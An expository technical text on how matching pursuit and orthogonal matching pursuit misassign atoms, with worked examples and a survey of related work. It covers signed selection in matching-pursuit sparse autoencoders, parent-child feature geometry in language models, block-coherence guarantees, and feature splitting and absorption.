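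After step 3 the residual lies entirely in the third coordinate, where only c has a nonzero entry, so MP picks c again and reduces its coefficient. This puts some of e₁ and e₂ back into the residual, and the same three picks repeat with smaller changes. Each cycle multiplies c's coefficient by 0.72. After step 3n + 1, c has the coefficient 1.2 × 0.72ⁿ, and e₁ and e₂ each have 1 − 0.72ⁿ. None of the three reaches its correct value in a finite number of steps. The wrong atom, c, has the largest coefficient until step 8, and its coefficient doesn't fall below 0.01 until step 46.

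The factor 0.72 is the squared length of c's projection onto the plane of e₁ and e₂. If c overlaps each of them by a, the factor is 2a², so MP corrects the mistake more slowly the closer c lies to that plane. With a = 0.7, the first pick leaves only 2% of the input's squared length unexplained, but MP takes until step 106 to halve c's coefficient. This is because MP uses only the residual to make corrections, and a wrong atom that fits well leaves a small residual.

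### What refitting repairs

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) also picks c first. At the second step e₁ and e₂ tie, and if OMP takes e₁, the refit gives

0.9375c + 0.4375e₁

with a squared error of 0.4375. At the third step OMP adds e₂. Only one combination of the three atoms equals x, and the refit returns it: 1 for e₁, 1 for e₂ and exactly 0 for c.

This is called delayed recovery. A wrong atom enters early, the true atoms follow, and a refit then sets the wrong atom's coefficient to zero, so OMP finds the correct code after more than k steps. This happens whenever OMP has picked every true atom before the residual reaches zero, because the atoms it picks are always linearly independent. The wrong atom stays in the code until OMP has picked all the true ones. With a budget of two atoms, the true number, OMP would have returned c and e₁ and missed e₂.

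When the input is noisy, the refit doesn't fully remove c. If the input is (1, 1, 0.1), the algorithm picks the same three atoms, and the refit gives c a coefficient of 0.19 and lowers those of e₁ and e₂ to 0.89 each. Of the three atoms, only c has a nonzero third coordinate, so least squares uses it to fit the noise.

The delay can also be very long. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, give an example that Chen found in 1993. The signal s has length 1 and is an equal mixture of ten single-coordinate atoms in 1,024 dimensions. Each of the other 1,014 atoms combines s with a coordinate of its own, as √0.2 s + √0.8 eᵢ. At the first step the true atoms score 0.32 and the wrong ones 0.45. Refitting shrinks the scores of all the unpicked atoms in the same proportion, so OMP picks all 1,014 wrong atoms before any true one. After m wrong picks the squared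 error is

0.8 / (1 + 0.2(m − 1))

After 100 steps it is below 4%, though all 100 atoms are wrong. Chen and colleagues concede that such examples are somewhat artificial.

### A missing direction and a shared one

A component can also spread over several atoms because the dictionary has no atom for it. Suppose x has length 1 and lies midway between two atoms, a₁ and a₂, at 20 degrees from each. The atoms are 40 degrees apart, so their inner product is 0.77. Both have an inner product of 0.94 with x. If MP breaks the tie by picking a₁, the residual's inner product with a₂ is 0.22, so the coefficients after two steps are 0.94 and 0.22. MP then subtracts 0.17 from the coefficient of a₁, adds 0.13 to that of a₂, and continues in smaller and smaller steps towards 0.53 for each. OMP reaches 0.53 for both at its second step.

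The dictionary has no atom in the direction of x, so no choice of atoms could have been right. A better solver changes only how a₁ and a₂ divide the component between them. If x turns slightly past the midpoint, MP picks a₂ first, and the coefficients of a₁ and a₂ after two steps swap from about 0.94 and 0.22 to about 0.22 and 0.94. OMP's coefficients hardly change. With a two-step MP encoder, a₁ would therefore look strongly active on some inputs and weakly active on nearly identical ones.

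The division can be just as uneven when both atoms are correct. Let x = a₁ + a₂, where the atoms have an inner product of 0.5. Each atom then has an inner product of 1.5 with x. If MP picks a₁ first, it gives a₁ the coefficient 1.5 and then gives a₂ only 0.75, whereas OMP gives both atoms the coefficient 1. MP finds the right support in two steps, but its coefficient for one atom is twice the other's, even though the two components are equally strong.

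For a general inner product ρ, the first two coefficients are

1 + ρ  and  1 − ρ²

and their ratio is 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 they are 1.9 and 0.19, a ratio of ten to one. The score of a₁ counts its own component plus the part of a₂ that lies along a₁. MP subtracts both at once, which leaves only the part of a₂ that is perpendicular to a₁. The first atom chosen therefore takes the whole shared part. The wrong atom c did the same in the three-atom example, where it took the parts of e₁ and e₂ that lay along c and left them 0.28 each.

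If the overlap is negative, the first atom's coefficient is too small at first instead of too large. At ρ = −0.5 the first two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.75, and later picks add to both until they approach 1.

### Selecting the largest signed projection

MP corrects an excessive coefficient by picking the atom again with a negative coefficient, which it can do because it selects atoms by the absolute value of their projections. The matching pursuit sparse autoencoder (MP-SAE) adds up the coefficients of repeated picks, but it selects the latent with the largest signed projection. This selection rule appears in Algorithm 1 of *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Costa and colleagues, and in the formula that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give.

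In the three-atom example, signed selection makes the same first three picks. The scores of e₁, e₂ and c are then 0, 0 and −0.336. The largest is 0, so at every later step the encoder picks e₁ or e₂ with a coefficient of zero, and the coefficient of c stays at 1.2. In general, signed selection can lower a coefficient only when every atom has a negative score. The two-atom examples stall in the same way if the dictionary contains no other atoms.

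| Input | Signed selection stalls at | Absolute selection tends towards | Share of squared length left unexplained by signed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ + e₂, with c in the dictionary | 1.2c + 0.28e₁ + 0.28e₂ | e₁ + e₂ | 20% |
| Midway between atoms 40° apart | 0.94a₁ + 0.22a₂ | 0.53a₁ + 0.53a₂ | 7% |
| a₁ + a₂, inner product 0.5 | 1.5a₁ + 0.75a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | 6% |

The first row contradicts a claim in both papers by Costa and colleagues that, given unlimited steps, the MP-SAE's reconstruction converges to the projection of x onto the span of the atoms. Both papers cite Mallat and Zhang's theorem for this, but that theorem applies to MP with absolute-value selection. The three atoms in the example span the whole space, so the claim implies that the error should approach zero, yet signed selection never gets the squared error below 0.40. The papers' other main guarantee, that the error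 never rises, does hold.

Convergence returns if the dictionary has an atom with a positive score for every possible residual. A large dictionary with atoms pointing in all directions will usually meet this condition. But the correction then has to come from other atoms, because the excessive coefficient still can't go down. Suppose the dictionary also contains −e₃ = (0, 0, −1). After picking c, the encoder picks −e₃ to cancel the unwanted third coordinate. Now c has the highest score again, and the two alternate. The code approaches

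1.67c + 0.88(−e₃)

which equals e₁ + e₂ exactly. The encoder never picks e₁ or e₂, and c's coefficient has grown instead of shrinking.

Some evidence suggests that trained MP-SAEs don't often stall. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa et al.) reports that the error kept falling when the encoder ran for more steps than in training, on image models and on a small language model. It also reports that the residual is often nearly perpendicular to all the atoms chosen so far. In a stall like the one in the example, the residual is not perpendicular to c, since the cosine of the angle between them is −0.53. But we would also expect both findings if other atoms were compensating for an excessive coefficient, so they don't show that the coefficients are right.

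Stopping rules also matter. In their synthetic experiments, Costa and colleagues stop the encoder when the residual's length falls below 0.05 or the set of active latents no longer changes, which prevents endless loops. The second rule would end the three-atom example with c still at 1.2. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), by David Chanin, describes an encoder that likewise selects the latent with the highest dot product with the residual and uses a variable number of latents per input. Some versions stop when they select the same latent repeatedly, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave this rule out because nobody has shown that it helps. Even with absolute-value selection, such a rule could stop MP before it finishes correcting c's coefficient, because MP lowers that coefficient by selecting c again.

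### Corrective atoms in signal processing

Signal processing researchers met these problems in the 1990s, with dictionaries of waveforms. Chen and colleagues call MP myopic, and warn that it may choose wrongly in its first few steps and then use most of the remaining steps to correct those errors. Their test signal, TwinSine, is the sum of two cosines whose frequencies are closer together than the classical resolution limit. The dictionary contains cosines at four times as many frequencies as a basis needs. MP first picked a cosine with a frequency between the two true ones, which resembles both components as c resembles e₁ and e₂. It then made alternating corrections, and the resulting coefficients suggested an elaborate structure that the signal didn't have. Basis pursuit found the two true frequencies.

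A second signal, Carbon, contains six atoms: a spike, a sinusoid, and four short waveforms that are neighbours in time and frequency. MP handled the spike and the sinusoid fairly well but made mistakes on the four neighbours, even though these are perpendicular to one another, like e₁ and e₂. Basis pursuit identified all six.

The same paper adapts an example by DeVore and Temlyakov in which plain MP never finishes. The signal is an equal mixture of ten spikes, and the dictionary contains every single spike plus one extra atom, which has equal weight on the same ten positions and a tail that fades over all the later ones. MP picks this atom first because its inner product with the signal is about 0.93, compared with 0.32 for each true spike. The atom's tail adds error where the signal is zero, and MP must cancel it with further spikes. After m steps the error is still of order 1/√m, even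 though the ten true spikes would represent the signal exactly.

These signals are synthetic sums of known atoms, so it is clear which picks were wrong. Sturm and Shynk studied signals that have no true list of atoms in *Sparse Approximation and the Pursuit of Meaningful Signal Models With Interference Adaptation* (2010). Their dictionary combined spikes with Gabor atoms, which are oscillations that swell and fade symmetrically. On a signal with a sudden onset, OMP placed many atoms in the silence before it. These atoms describe nothing in the signal and only cancel parts of other atoms.

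Orthogonal least squares (OLS) had a similar problem on a signal with two humps. It began with one long atom spanning both humps, then used a shorter one to remove the excess. OLS had the smallest error of the three greedy methods at nearly every step, and with 34 atoms it reduced the residual energy to a millionth of the signal's. But most of those atoms corrected the first few. Sturm and Shynk argue that two atoms, each the size of one hump, would have described the signal better.

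A term's interference measures correction. It is the term's inner product with the sum of all the other terms in the model, so it is positive if the term reinforces the others and negative if it cancels them. Every atom that peaked before the onset in the first signal had negative interference, as did almost all of the OLS model of the two humps.

They also prove that MP cannot avoid correction. Let the terms be c₁g₁, c₂g₂ and so on, with a separate term for each pick, and suppose they sum to x. Adding up the interference of all the terms gives

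total interference = ‖x‖² − (c₁² + c₂² + …)

By the Pythagorean identity, each MP step reduces the squared error by exactly cₜ², so the squared coefficients add up to ‖x‖² and the cross terms between atoms sum to zero. Any reinforcement between overlapping atoms is therefore matched by an equal amount of cancellation. OMP's cross terms don't have to sum to zero. For a₁ + a₂ with an inner product of 0.5, OMP gives both atoms a coefficient of 1. The squared norm is 3 and the squared coefficients add up to 2, so the cross terms sum to 1 and the two atoms only reinforce each other.

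The identity also holds for signed selection if the error goes to zero. Signed selection normally gives non-negative coefficients, so the cancellation has to come from pairs of atoms with negative inner products, such as c and −e₃. An MP-SAE that reconstructs its inputs accurately and uses positively overlapping atoms together must therefore also use atoms that point partly against each other.

Some corrective atoms result from a poor dictionary. Goodwin and Vetterli (1999), in *Matching Pursuit and Atomic Signal Models Based on Recursive Filter Banks*, applied MP to a damped sinusoid, which starts suddenly and then dies away. The best symmetric Gabor atom had the right frequency but started before the sound did. This produced a pre-echo (energy in the reconstruction before the original sound begins), which later steps had to remove with short atoms.

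Goodwin and Vetterli then modelled the start of a gong strike with 5, 10, 20 and 40 atoms, using either symmetric Gabor atoms or damped sinusoids. They designed the two dictionaries so that their mean squared errors would fall at similar rates. Only the Gabor model had a pre-echo, which it used later atoms to reduce. The damped sinusoids match the sudden onset, but this dictionary also needed small atoms at late stages to correct errors in the early ones. As in the missing-direction example, the problem came from the available atoms, and Goodwin and Vetterli addressed it by changing the dictionary.

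### Good reconstructions from wrong atoms

The gong models had similar errors but very different contents. This can happen partly because some wrong atoms are nearly identical to the right ones. If two atoms are 5 degrees apart, replacing one with a suitable multiple of the other adds a squared error of only 0.0076 for a coefficient of 1. Yet such a pair makes the dictionary's coherence at least 0.996, so the usual guarantees cover only a single active atom.

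Giryes and Elad, in *OMP with Highly Coherent Dictionaries*, turn this into a theorem by asking only that the algorithm recover the signal, not its coefficients. They treat two atoms as near-twins if the sine of the angle between them is at most ε, and they define a version of coherence, μ_ε, that ignores near-twins. Their variant of OMP never picks a near-twin of an atom it already has. If the true atoms include no near-twins of each other and

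k < (1 + 1/μ_ε)/2 − (a term proportional to ε)

then after k steps the code contains each true atom or a near-twin of it. For atoms of length 1, the squared error is at most ε² times the square of the sum of absolute coefficients. The result extends to ordinary OMP under a further condition.

The term proportional to ε means the theorem covers few cases. When k coefficients are equal and the algorithm is given the whole signal, the condition can hold only if ε is below 1/(4k). For three atoms, near-twins must be less than about 5 degrees apart, and for the 34 atoms in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, less than about half a degree. Giryes and Elad ran simulations with 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, in highly correlated pairs. Their algorithm's first estimate typically had an error of order ε. When they added the near-twins of all the chosen atoms and refitted, they recovered the signal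 almost perfectly over much of the tested range, and they report the same performance for ordinary OMP.

In the three-atom example, the component is spread over several atoms because an overcomplete dictionary offers more than one exact way to write the same vector. Near-twins aren't the cause, since c is 53 degrees from both e₁ and e₂. If the dictionary contains e₃ as well as e₁, e₂ and c, OMP picks c, then e₃, and stops with the code 1.67c − 0.88e₃ and no error. The delayed recovery of e₁ and e₂ never happens because no residual is left. This code and e₁ + e₂ both have zero error and use two atoms, so neither measure distinguishes them. Only the sum of absolute coefficients, which basis pursuit minimises, favours e₁ + e₂.

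Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar problem when they trained five autoencoder designs on synthetic data. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, the MP-SAEs explained more of the variance and the other designs explained less, but the MP-SAEs matched the features less well than before. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs use the overlaps to improve reconstruction. Because these models learned their own dictionaries, the result doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from selection and how much from the learned atoms.

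In compression, it matters little which atoms are chosen. The sender transmits a list of atoms and coefficients, and the receiver adds up the weighted atoms, so c with e₃ works as well as e₁ with e₂. A wrong pick matters only if it lengthens the list or leaves an error that people notice, such as an audible pre-echo. Sturm and Shynk therefore distinguish a model's efficiency, meaning how few atoms it needs for a given error, from its meaningfulness, which requires the atoms to correspond to structures in the signal. The OLS model of the two humps was efficient but not very meaningful.

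Interpretability researchers need meaningful codes because they read each active latent as evidence that a particular concept is present. Suppose e₁ stands for "French", e₂ for "legal text" and c for "newspaper article". The code 1.67c − 0.88e₃ reconstructs a French legal text perfectly, but it includes "newspaper article" and neither of the concepts actually present. The code 1.2c + 0.28e₁ + 0.28e₂ includes the right concepts, but with misleadingly small coefficients. If a researcher deleted the "newspaper article" term from that code to test its effect, they would also remove 72% of each of the "French" and "legal text" components.

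## What changes when one atom is a special case of another?

On the French legal text, matching pursuit (MP) picked "newspaper article", a concept that wasn't in the text. MP can also pick an atom that does describe the input but leaves nothing for another correct atom to represent. Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length 1, where p stands for "animal" and q for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A text about animals in general has the activation p, and a text about a dog has the activation p + q. "Animal" is the parent feature and "dog" the child, since the child is active only when the parent is.

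If the dictionary contains p and q, both score 1 on the dog text. MP picks one and then the other, each with a coefficient of 1, and the residual is zero.

Now replace q with a single atom for the whole concept of a dog:

d = (p + q)/√2

On the same text, p scores 1 and d scores 1.41. MP picks d with coefficient √2, which reproduces the input exactly, so it stops without using the "animal" atom, even though the text is about an animal.

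A better algorithm would not change this. Because p and d are linearly independent, √2d is the only exact code, so orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), basis pursuit and an exhaustive search over supports all return it. The Exact Recovery Condition also holds, because its value is 0.71 with d as the true atom and p as the wrong one, which is below the limit of 1.

Putting q back into the dictionary alongside p and d doesn't help either. The code p + q is available again, but it uses two atoms instead of one, and its coefficients add up to 2 instead of 1.41. A search for the fewest atoms and basis pursuit both select d. In the earlier example with e₁, e₂ and c, an exact search for the best pair returned e₁ and e₂, which showed that MP's first pick was a mistake. Here the exact search selects d, as MP did. The greedy step made no error by its own objective, and the parent went unused because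 the dictionary made it redundant.

The parent atom still works on other animals. Let a hamster text be p + h, with h perpendicular to p and q. Then p scores 1 and d scores 0.71, so MP picks p with the correct coefficient of 1. So p is active on hamsters and on animals in general, but not on dogs. A researcher who examined only the texts on which p was active would find an animal every time and have no reason to suspect that dogs were missing. In trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), this pattern is called feature absorption.

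The reconstruction √2d loses nothing. Its inner product with p is 1, so it contains p in full, and only the list of active atoms is misleading.

### When the child atom wins

Not every mention of a dog need be equally dog-like. Let the input be p + εq, where ε is the strength of the specific part. The scores are

p: 1  and  d: (1 + ε)/√2

so MP picks d first when ε is above √2 − 1, or about 0.414. All atoms have length 1, so the largest score belongs to the atom at the smallest angle to the input. The atom d is 45 degrees from p, and an input with ε = 0.414 lies at 22.5 degrees, exactly halfway. If d is at an angle θ from p instead, the threshold is tan(θ/2). For a child atom only 20 degrees from its parent, a specific part of 0.18 is enough.

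The first pick doesn't settle the final coefficients. At ε = 0.6, MP gives d a coefficient of 1.13, then gives p 0.2, and continues with smaller corrections towards

0.4p + 0.85d

OMP reaches this code, the only exact one, at its second step. The parent's coefficient is 0.4 even though the parent is fully present in the input. Only the atom d contains q, and using enough of d to supply 0.6q also supplies 0.6p, which leaves 0.4p for the parent atom. In general the parent's coefficient is 1 − ε, so it falls as the text becomes more dog-like, although the amount of "animal" stays the same.

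The signed selection in MP-SAE stalls before making these corrections.

| ε | First pick | Parent's coefficient in the exact code | Parent's coefficient with signed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | p | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | d | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | d | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | d | −0.5 | 0 |

At ε = 0.3, refitting reconstructs the input more accurately than signed selection but gives a more misleading coefficient for p. The first step sets this coefficient to the correct value, 1, and refitting lowers it to 0.7 so that d can supply the missing 0.3q. Signed selection leaves it at 1 and accepts some reconstruction error. But under signed selection, the coefficient drops from 1 to 0.29 as ε crosses 0.414, so two almost identical texts can get very different coefficients for "animal". Once ε reaches 1, using p cannot improve the reconstruction if coefficients must be non-negative.

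### The geometry of parents and children in language models

These examples assume that what a child adds is perpendicular to its parent. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect this and report that it roughly holds. They study a model's last step, which takes the inner product of the final activation with a stored vector for each token (a word or word fragment). The larger the inner product, the more probable the token. Before measuring angles, they whiten the token vectors by centring them and rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

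Their argument starts from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more probable without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". The change in the log-odds of two words is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between the two word vectors. This has to be zero for any two animal words, so all of them have the same inner product with the animal vector. From this, Park and colleagues prove that if such vectors exist, then

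v_parent ⊥ (v_child − v_parent)

The child's vector is thus the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part, just as the dog text was p + q. The cosine of the angle between parent and child is the parent's length divided by the child's, so the theorem does not make them perpendicular. When the added part is as long as the parent, the cosine is 0.71.

They tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words into categories and subcategories. The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the categories, and results on LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same. In another test, they added a vector pointing from "plant" to "animal". The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while those of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. Individual reptile-mammal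 pairs still moved, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so the separation is cleaner on average than for individual pairs.

The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening produces such right angles whether or not the concepts mean anything. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular to each other. The average of any three of these vectors a, b and c, each of length 1, can then represent a made-up category. Since a minus the average is perpendicular to the average, the theorem's prediction holds even for this category. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions and about 256,000 tokens, so the argument applies to it only approximately. But the post also shows similar plots for nonsense categories and for untrained, random token vectors.

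In reply, Park pointed to control experiments in a revised version of the paper. In the first, each category got a random parent, and the cosine moved far from zero. If a category and its supposed parent were perpendicular and equally long, as random vectors in many dimensions tend to be, the cosine would be −0.71. A value near zero requires the child to contain a full copy of the parent. A second control shuffled the token vectors among the words, and the cosine stayed near zero. This happened because every word in the "dog" set is also in the "animal" set, so the two estimates share data. Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the words. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

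That answers the claim that the right angles come only from whitening and high dimension, but it doesn't show that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and that this tendency decays roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built word vectors from this decay curve alone and repeated the test. The differences were close to perpendicular to the parents, as in Gemma 2B, but not exactly perpendicular, even with no noise in the word-vector model. The geometry of parents and children thus seems to be another case of co-occurring features acquiring related directions, and p ⊥ q is an approximation.

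SAEs are usually trained on activations from a model's intermediate layers, where Park and colleagues call the geometry an open question. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied these layers in four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They fitted linear maps from a child's activation to its parent's, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan", and tested them on held-out branches of the hierarchy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent for 52% of research topics, 72% of organisms and 93% of organisations. Much of the hierarchy is therefore linearly readable in these layers, but the maps' accuracy doesn't test for right angles.

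Even exact right angles would not determine which atoms an SAE learns, because the pairs p, q and p, d span the same plane and can reproduce the same activations. Park and colleagues warn that the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" are strongly collinear and may be hard for an SAE to disentangle. They suggest representing a hierarchy by its top-level vector and the differences between successive levels, which amounts to choosing q over d.

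Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, do this by hand for CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in one space. Each atom in their dictionary is a category's vector minus its parent's, and they also find that these differences are nearly perpendicular to the parents. As in the example above, they use differences because with whole-category atoms, the sparsest explanation of a cat picture would be just "cat".

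Difference atoms make the parent necessary again, but they can overlap with one another too much for a greedy method. Nguyen and colleagues set each parent to the average of its children, so the differences below it sum to zero. The differences are exact opposites when there are two children, and each pair has an inner product of −0.5 when there are three equally spaced children. Ordinary OMP also ignores the hierarchy and may choose "animal" and "vehicle" for the same picture. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a version that considers only the children of the last atom chosen and keeps several candidate paths open. On synthetic data with 3,280 atoms in 50 dimensions, where the correct support was always a path from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom, this version found more of the correct atoms and fewer wrong ones than ordinary OMP.

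### Conditional orthogonality

*From Flat to Hierarchical* turns Park and colleagues' result into a condition on a dictionary. Assign every atom to a level of the hierarchy. The dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever dᵢ and dⱼ are on different levels

Atoms on the same level may overlap by any amount. The dictionary of p and q meets the condition, with p on the first level and q on the second. The dictionary of p and d violates it, because the parent p and child d are on different levels but have an inner product of 0.71. The definition therefore covers the case where MP recovers the parent and excludes the case where MP does not select it.

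The paper presents its definition of conditional orthogonality as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues, but the definition differs from their theorem in two ways. The theorem is about differences between concept vectors, so it implies nothing about orthogonality between atoms unless the atoms are those differences. The theorem also covers only concepts on one line of descent, while the definition requires "vehicle" to be orthogonal to the part that distinguishes dogs from other animals, just because the two are on different levels.

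When the condition holds, picking an atom on one level doesn't change the scores on any other level. MP then behaves as if it were running separately on each level, so the errors from the previous two sections can occur only among atoms on the same level. They can still occur among siblings. If e₁, e₂ and c are siblings, the condition permits their overlaps of 0.6, and MP picks c on e₁ + e₂ as before.

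*From Flat to Hierarchical* also argues that MP promotes conditional orthogonality, because after each step the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. This effect is weaker than it sounds, because the next atom need not be perpendicular to the last one. An atom that overlaps the last pick by ρ can still score up to √(1 − ρ²) times the residual's length. For an overlap of 0.71, that is 71% of the maximum, which is often enough for the atom to be chosen. On p + 0.6q, MP picks d and then p, which is 45 degrees from d.

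### The right family but not the right member

A dictionary that contains p and d has a coherence of 0.71, so the usual coherence guarantees cover only one active atom. But the overlap is confined to atoms for related concepts, and an atom for "truck" may overlap little with either p or d. Peotta, Jost and colleagues (2003), in *Sparse Approximation with Block Incoherent Dictionaries*, prove a guarantee for dictionaries of this sort. They divide the atoms into blocks and guarantee only that MP chooses from the right blocks.

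Their condition depends on three quantities besides m, the number of blocks that make up the input. The block coherence μ_B is the largest absolute inner product between atoms in different blocks. R is the largest number of dimensions that any one block spans. The third, ξ, measures overlap inside the blocks. For each block, choose a basis from its own atoms that is as close to perpendicular as possible, and take the largest total overlap between one basis atom and the others. ξ is the highest such total over all blocks. MP then picks atoms only from the right blocks, at every step, if

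(2m − 1)Rμ_B + ξ < 1

This is a slightly stricter form of the paper's condition, which uses a cumulative version of μ_B. (The paper's simplified bound, m < (1 − ξ)/(Rμ_B), is too loose by a factor of about two.) If every block is a single atom, R is 1 and ξ is 0, and the formula reduces to the familiar μ < 1/(2m − 1).

The proof follows that of the Exact Recovery Condition, but replaces the span of the true atoms with the span of the correct blocks. It involves no comparison between atoms in the same block, so it doesn't show which of them the algorithm will select.

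For a family consisting of p and d, R is 2 and ξ is 0.71. With one family active, MP selects only from that family if no outside atom overlaps p or d by more than 0.146. With two such families active, the limit falls to 0.049. Adding q to the family raises the one-family limit to 0.5, because p and q form a perpendicular basis and ξ becomes zero. Even so, MP still picks d on the dog text, and the parent remains inactive.

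Peotta and Vandergheynst (2007), in *Matching Pursuit with Block Incoherent Dictionaries*, stress that coherence inside a block can be arbitrarily large. A family can contain near-duplicates without weakening the guarantee if it also contains a reasonably spread-out basis. Families made only of a parent and whole-concept children often lack such a basis. For example, if p has two children, each 45 degrees from p and each with its own perpendicular part, ξ is 1.41 and the condition can't hold.

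Peotta and colleagues also prove a sharper version that replaces the true atoms in the Exact Recovery Condition with all the atoms of the right blocks. This version does cover such families, but the overlap it permits shrinks quickly as the number of children grows.

| Children in the family | Safe overlap with outside atoms, whole-concept atoms (p and the d's) | Safe overlap with outside atoms, difference atoms (p and the q's) |
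|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.09 |

These limits assume that only one family is active and that the q's are perpendicular. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, so a family of ten whole-concept children has no guarantee even against unrelated atoms. If outside overlaps reach 0.15, as they do in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, the guarantee covers families of up to five children with difference atoms, but no families with whole-concept atoms.

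Where the condition holds, reading a whole family is safer than reading a single latent. On a text about dogs, MP would activate something from the animal family and nothing from the vehicle family, whichever member it chose. The inner product of p with the sum of the family's weighted atoms would then recover how strongly "animal" is present. At ε = 0.6, for example, it is 0.4 + 0.85 × 0.71, or about 1.

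The guarantee relies on MP selecting atoms by absolute value, so it doesn't hold for MP-SAE, which selects by signed value. At ε = 0.6, signed selection at one step leaves a residual of −0.2q, for which p scores 0 and d scores −0.14. The next step then selects any outside atom with a positive score over both p and d.

How to draw the boundaries between families is also unclear, because hierarchies are nested and whole-concept vectors include their ancestors' parts. Suppose "dog" is the sum of an organism part, an animal part and a dog part, and "rose" is the sum of the same organism part, a plant part and a rose part. If all the parts are equally long and perpendicular, "dog" and "rose" overlap by 1/3, which is too much for any of the whole-concept families in the table. Difference atoms avoid this overlap because the organism part belongs to a single atom.

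Larger blocks would keep more of the shared ancestors inside one block, but they span more dimensions. Sakata and colleagues found that information about a hierarchy lies in subspaces that tend to be specific to one domain, such as locations or organisms. These subspaces resemble the blocks that the theorem needs, but they have roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, in models with 3,000 to 5,000 activation dimensions. With R at 150 and a perfectly perpendicular basis, the block condition would require every overlap between domains to be below 0.007, while two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by 0.016.

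## What are feature splitting and feature absorption, and how are they measured?

The examples so far have taken the atoms as given, but an SAE learns its atoms, and which ones it learns depends partly on how many latents it has. In feature splitting, a latent in a small SAE is replaced by several more specific latents in a larger one. A latent for mathematics, for example, can split into separate latents for algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) credits the first description to Bricken and colleagues, who reported feature splitting in 2023 for a language model with a single layer. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their SAE with 4,096 latents had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text.

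Splitting has two possible explanations. The narrow features may be the ones the model uses, in which case a small SAE merges them because it has too few latents. Or the narrow latents may be composites that training produces because activating one composite is sparser than activating several parts. Some evidence favours the second explanation. Chanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

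### Counting splits

Measuring splitting requires a concept whose presence can always be determined, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it.

In one of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, two latents align with the letter L. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with lowercase "l", and latent 7657 is active on tokens that start with uppercase "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this much of a problem, because a person can easily identify both latents and use them together.

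To detect a split, they use a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that takes only k latents as input. They first train a classifier on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They then keep the k latents with the largest weights and train a new classifier on those alone. They score it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it labels positive). If going from k to k + 1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the extra latent as a split.

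For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. For N, no extra latent raised it by as much as 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 separates letters like L from letters like N well, and 0.03 is roughly the middle of that range. By this test, splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0. *Tree SAE* (2026) also uses a threshold of 0.03.

The test detects a split into a few large parts, but it can miss a split into hundreds of small ones, since each may add too little to F1. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted the small parts directly in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They took the set of tokens that represented a letter in an SAE with about 4,000 latents, then counted the latents in an SAE with about 65,000 latents that had at least half of their tokens in that set. At an L0 of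 40, the median count was 579, and these latents together covered 75% of the set.

Splitting does not always get steadily worse as an SAE gets wider. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tracks the best single detector for each first letter across nine SAE widths. For some letters, the detector's F1 falls with width and then rises again.

### Absorption in a toy model

A clean split replaces a general latent with narrow latents that together cover the original feature. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't fire on some inputs where the feature is present, and more specific latents fire on those inputs instead.

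Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a model with four features, whose directions were perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. Each input was the sum of the unit vectors for the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million inputs, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each.

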